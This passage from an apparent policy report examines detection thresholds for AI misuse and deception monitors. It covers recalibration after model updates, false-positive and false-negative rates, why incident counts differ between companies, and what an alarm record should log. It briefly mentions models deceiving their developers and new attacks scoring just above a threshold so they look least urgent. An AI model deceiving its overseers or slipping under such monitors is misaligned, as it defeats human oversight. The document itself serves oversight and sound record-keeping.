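Sidhu and colleagues make the most specific proposals on thresholds, in a July 2026 workshop paper. They recommend that companies recalibrate detection thresholds at fixed intervals, such as every month or quarter, and also after model updates, changes to safety filters and significant shifts in the data. They also recommend that companies log and validate each decision to recalibrate. The paper presents these proposals for good practice as a starting point, and no law discussed here contains them.

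Recalibrating after each change matters more than recalibrating on a schedule. If the update in the table above came the day after a quarterly recalibration, the service would miss about 670 additional target cases before the next scheduled recalibration. A schedule is still useful because ordinary traffic can change gradually, without a single event to prompt a check. Neither kind of recalibration replaces a test on saved target cases.

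Sidhu and colleagues also want companies to define how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and to record how many occur. A company can count false positives through ordinary review, but it can only estimate false negatives, using sampling or planted test cases.

They suggest ranking alarms by priority, merging duplicates and sending different kinds to different teams so that reviewers aren't overwhelmed. Any rule that suppresses alarms should be open to audit and should never hide severe categories or new kinds of anomaly. Keeping new kinds of anomaly visible is difficult with a detector that gives a single score, since a new kind of attack may score just above the threshold and look like the least urgent case in the queue.

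### Why incident counts are not comparable

Regulators and researchers will want to compare companies by the number of incidents they find. Suppose two companies use the same detector and each handle 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which are target cases. Company A sets its threshold for an FPR of 1% and Company B for 0.01%. With the two normal distributions used earlier, the TPR is 75% for Company A and 24% for Company B.

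| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarms a day | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Target cases among the alarms | 75 | 24 |
| Confirmed if reviewers read every alarm | 75 | 24 |
| Confirmed if reviewers read 1,000 at random | fewer than 1 | about 23 |
| Confirmed if reviewers read the 1,000 highest scores | about 23 | about 23 |

For the same amount of misuse, Company A confirms three times as many cases as Company B, the same number, or almost none, depending only on how it reviews its alarms. If reviewers read every alarm, dividing each company's confirmed cases by its TPR would remove the difference, but neither company is likely to know its TPR on real attacks accurately enough to do this.

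The comparison is even harder if one company counts suspicious messages and the other counts conversations. The laws leave a similar question open for incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or many, and how to count the harm one model causes across many people or deployments.

Counts of legally reportable incidents should vary less than counts of confirmed alarms, because a death or a power cut is usually noticed without a detector. But the two state laws also cover a model deceiving its developer, which may leave no visible damage, so the number of cases a company reports could depend heavily on how hard it looks. A company with sensitive deception probes and many reviewers might report more incidents than a careless competitor, and so appear more dangerous.

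### What a record of an alarm should contain

The reports require little information about detection. California's form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose is much longer and has fields for the model's version and the date of detection, but none for a detector's threshold or error rate.

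A regulator or court may later want to know what an alarm meant and when the company should have understood it. The evidence on thresholds suggests that the company can answer only if it stored the following with each alarm, although none of the reporting provisions above prescribes this list.

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and of the probe | Whether the probe and threshold fitted the model that was running |
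| Score and threshold | How far above the threshold the case was, and whether another setting would have missed it |
| Calibration set and its date | Which traffic the threshold was based on, and whether that traffic was out of date |
| Last measured FPR, with date and sample size | How many alarms to expect from benign traffic alone |
| Alarm unit | Whether one alarm stands for a token, a message, a conversation or a task |
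| Review outcome, with times and reasons | Whether the alarm was right, and when the company knew |

Sidhu and colleagues recommend some of this for incident monitoring in general. They want companies to record inputs, outputs, model versions and configuration settings, to keep a dated log of updates and changes to safety filters, and to store all of it so that tampering is detectable.

A useful entry might look like this. Version 7 of a probe, running on the model released on 1 September, gave a conversation a score of 4.1 at 9:05 on 8 September. The company had set the threshold at 3.6 on 2 September, using 20,000 benign conversations from August, for an FPR of 0.1% per conversation. On 5 September, the FPR was 0.13% on 10,000 other benign conversations. A reviewer confirmed the case at 14:20 on 9 September. An investigator can see that the company recalibrated after the update, that the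 threshold was working about as intended, and that confirmation took 29 hours. New York's 72 hours would end at 14:20 on 12 September if they ran from confirmation, or at 9:05 on 11 September if they ran from the alarm.

Without the threshold and the false positive rate, the same entry would show only that a program had flagged a conversation. The company could not easily refute a claim that the alarm had made the incident obvious, and it could not show that the alarm was more than noise.

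The company also needs records from times without alarms. It should log when the detector was switched off, which traffic it did not cover, and the results of tests with known target cases. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the detector found nothing in a given month or wasn't running.

Keeping such records conflicts with users' privacy. To recheck a threshold after an update, the company has to keep the text of benign prompts, most of them from users who did nothing wrong. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only strictly necessary data and removing identifying details where possible, but acknowledge that this can leave too little to fully reconstruct an incident. As a reasonable compromise, the company could keep the technical entries for every alarm, since they contain no user text, and delete the text of dismissed alarms after a short period. It can take the benign prompts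 for calibration from a separate sample, which it replaces as traffic changes.
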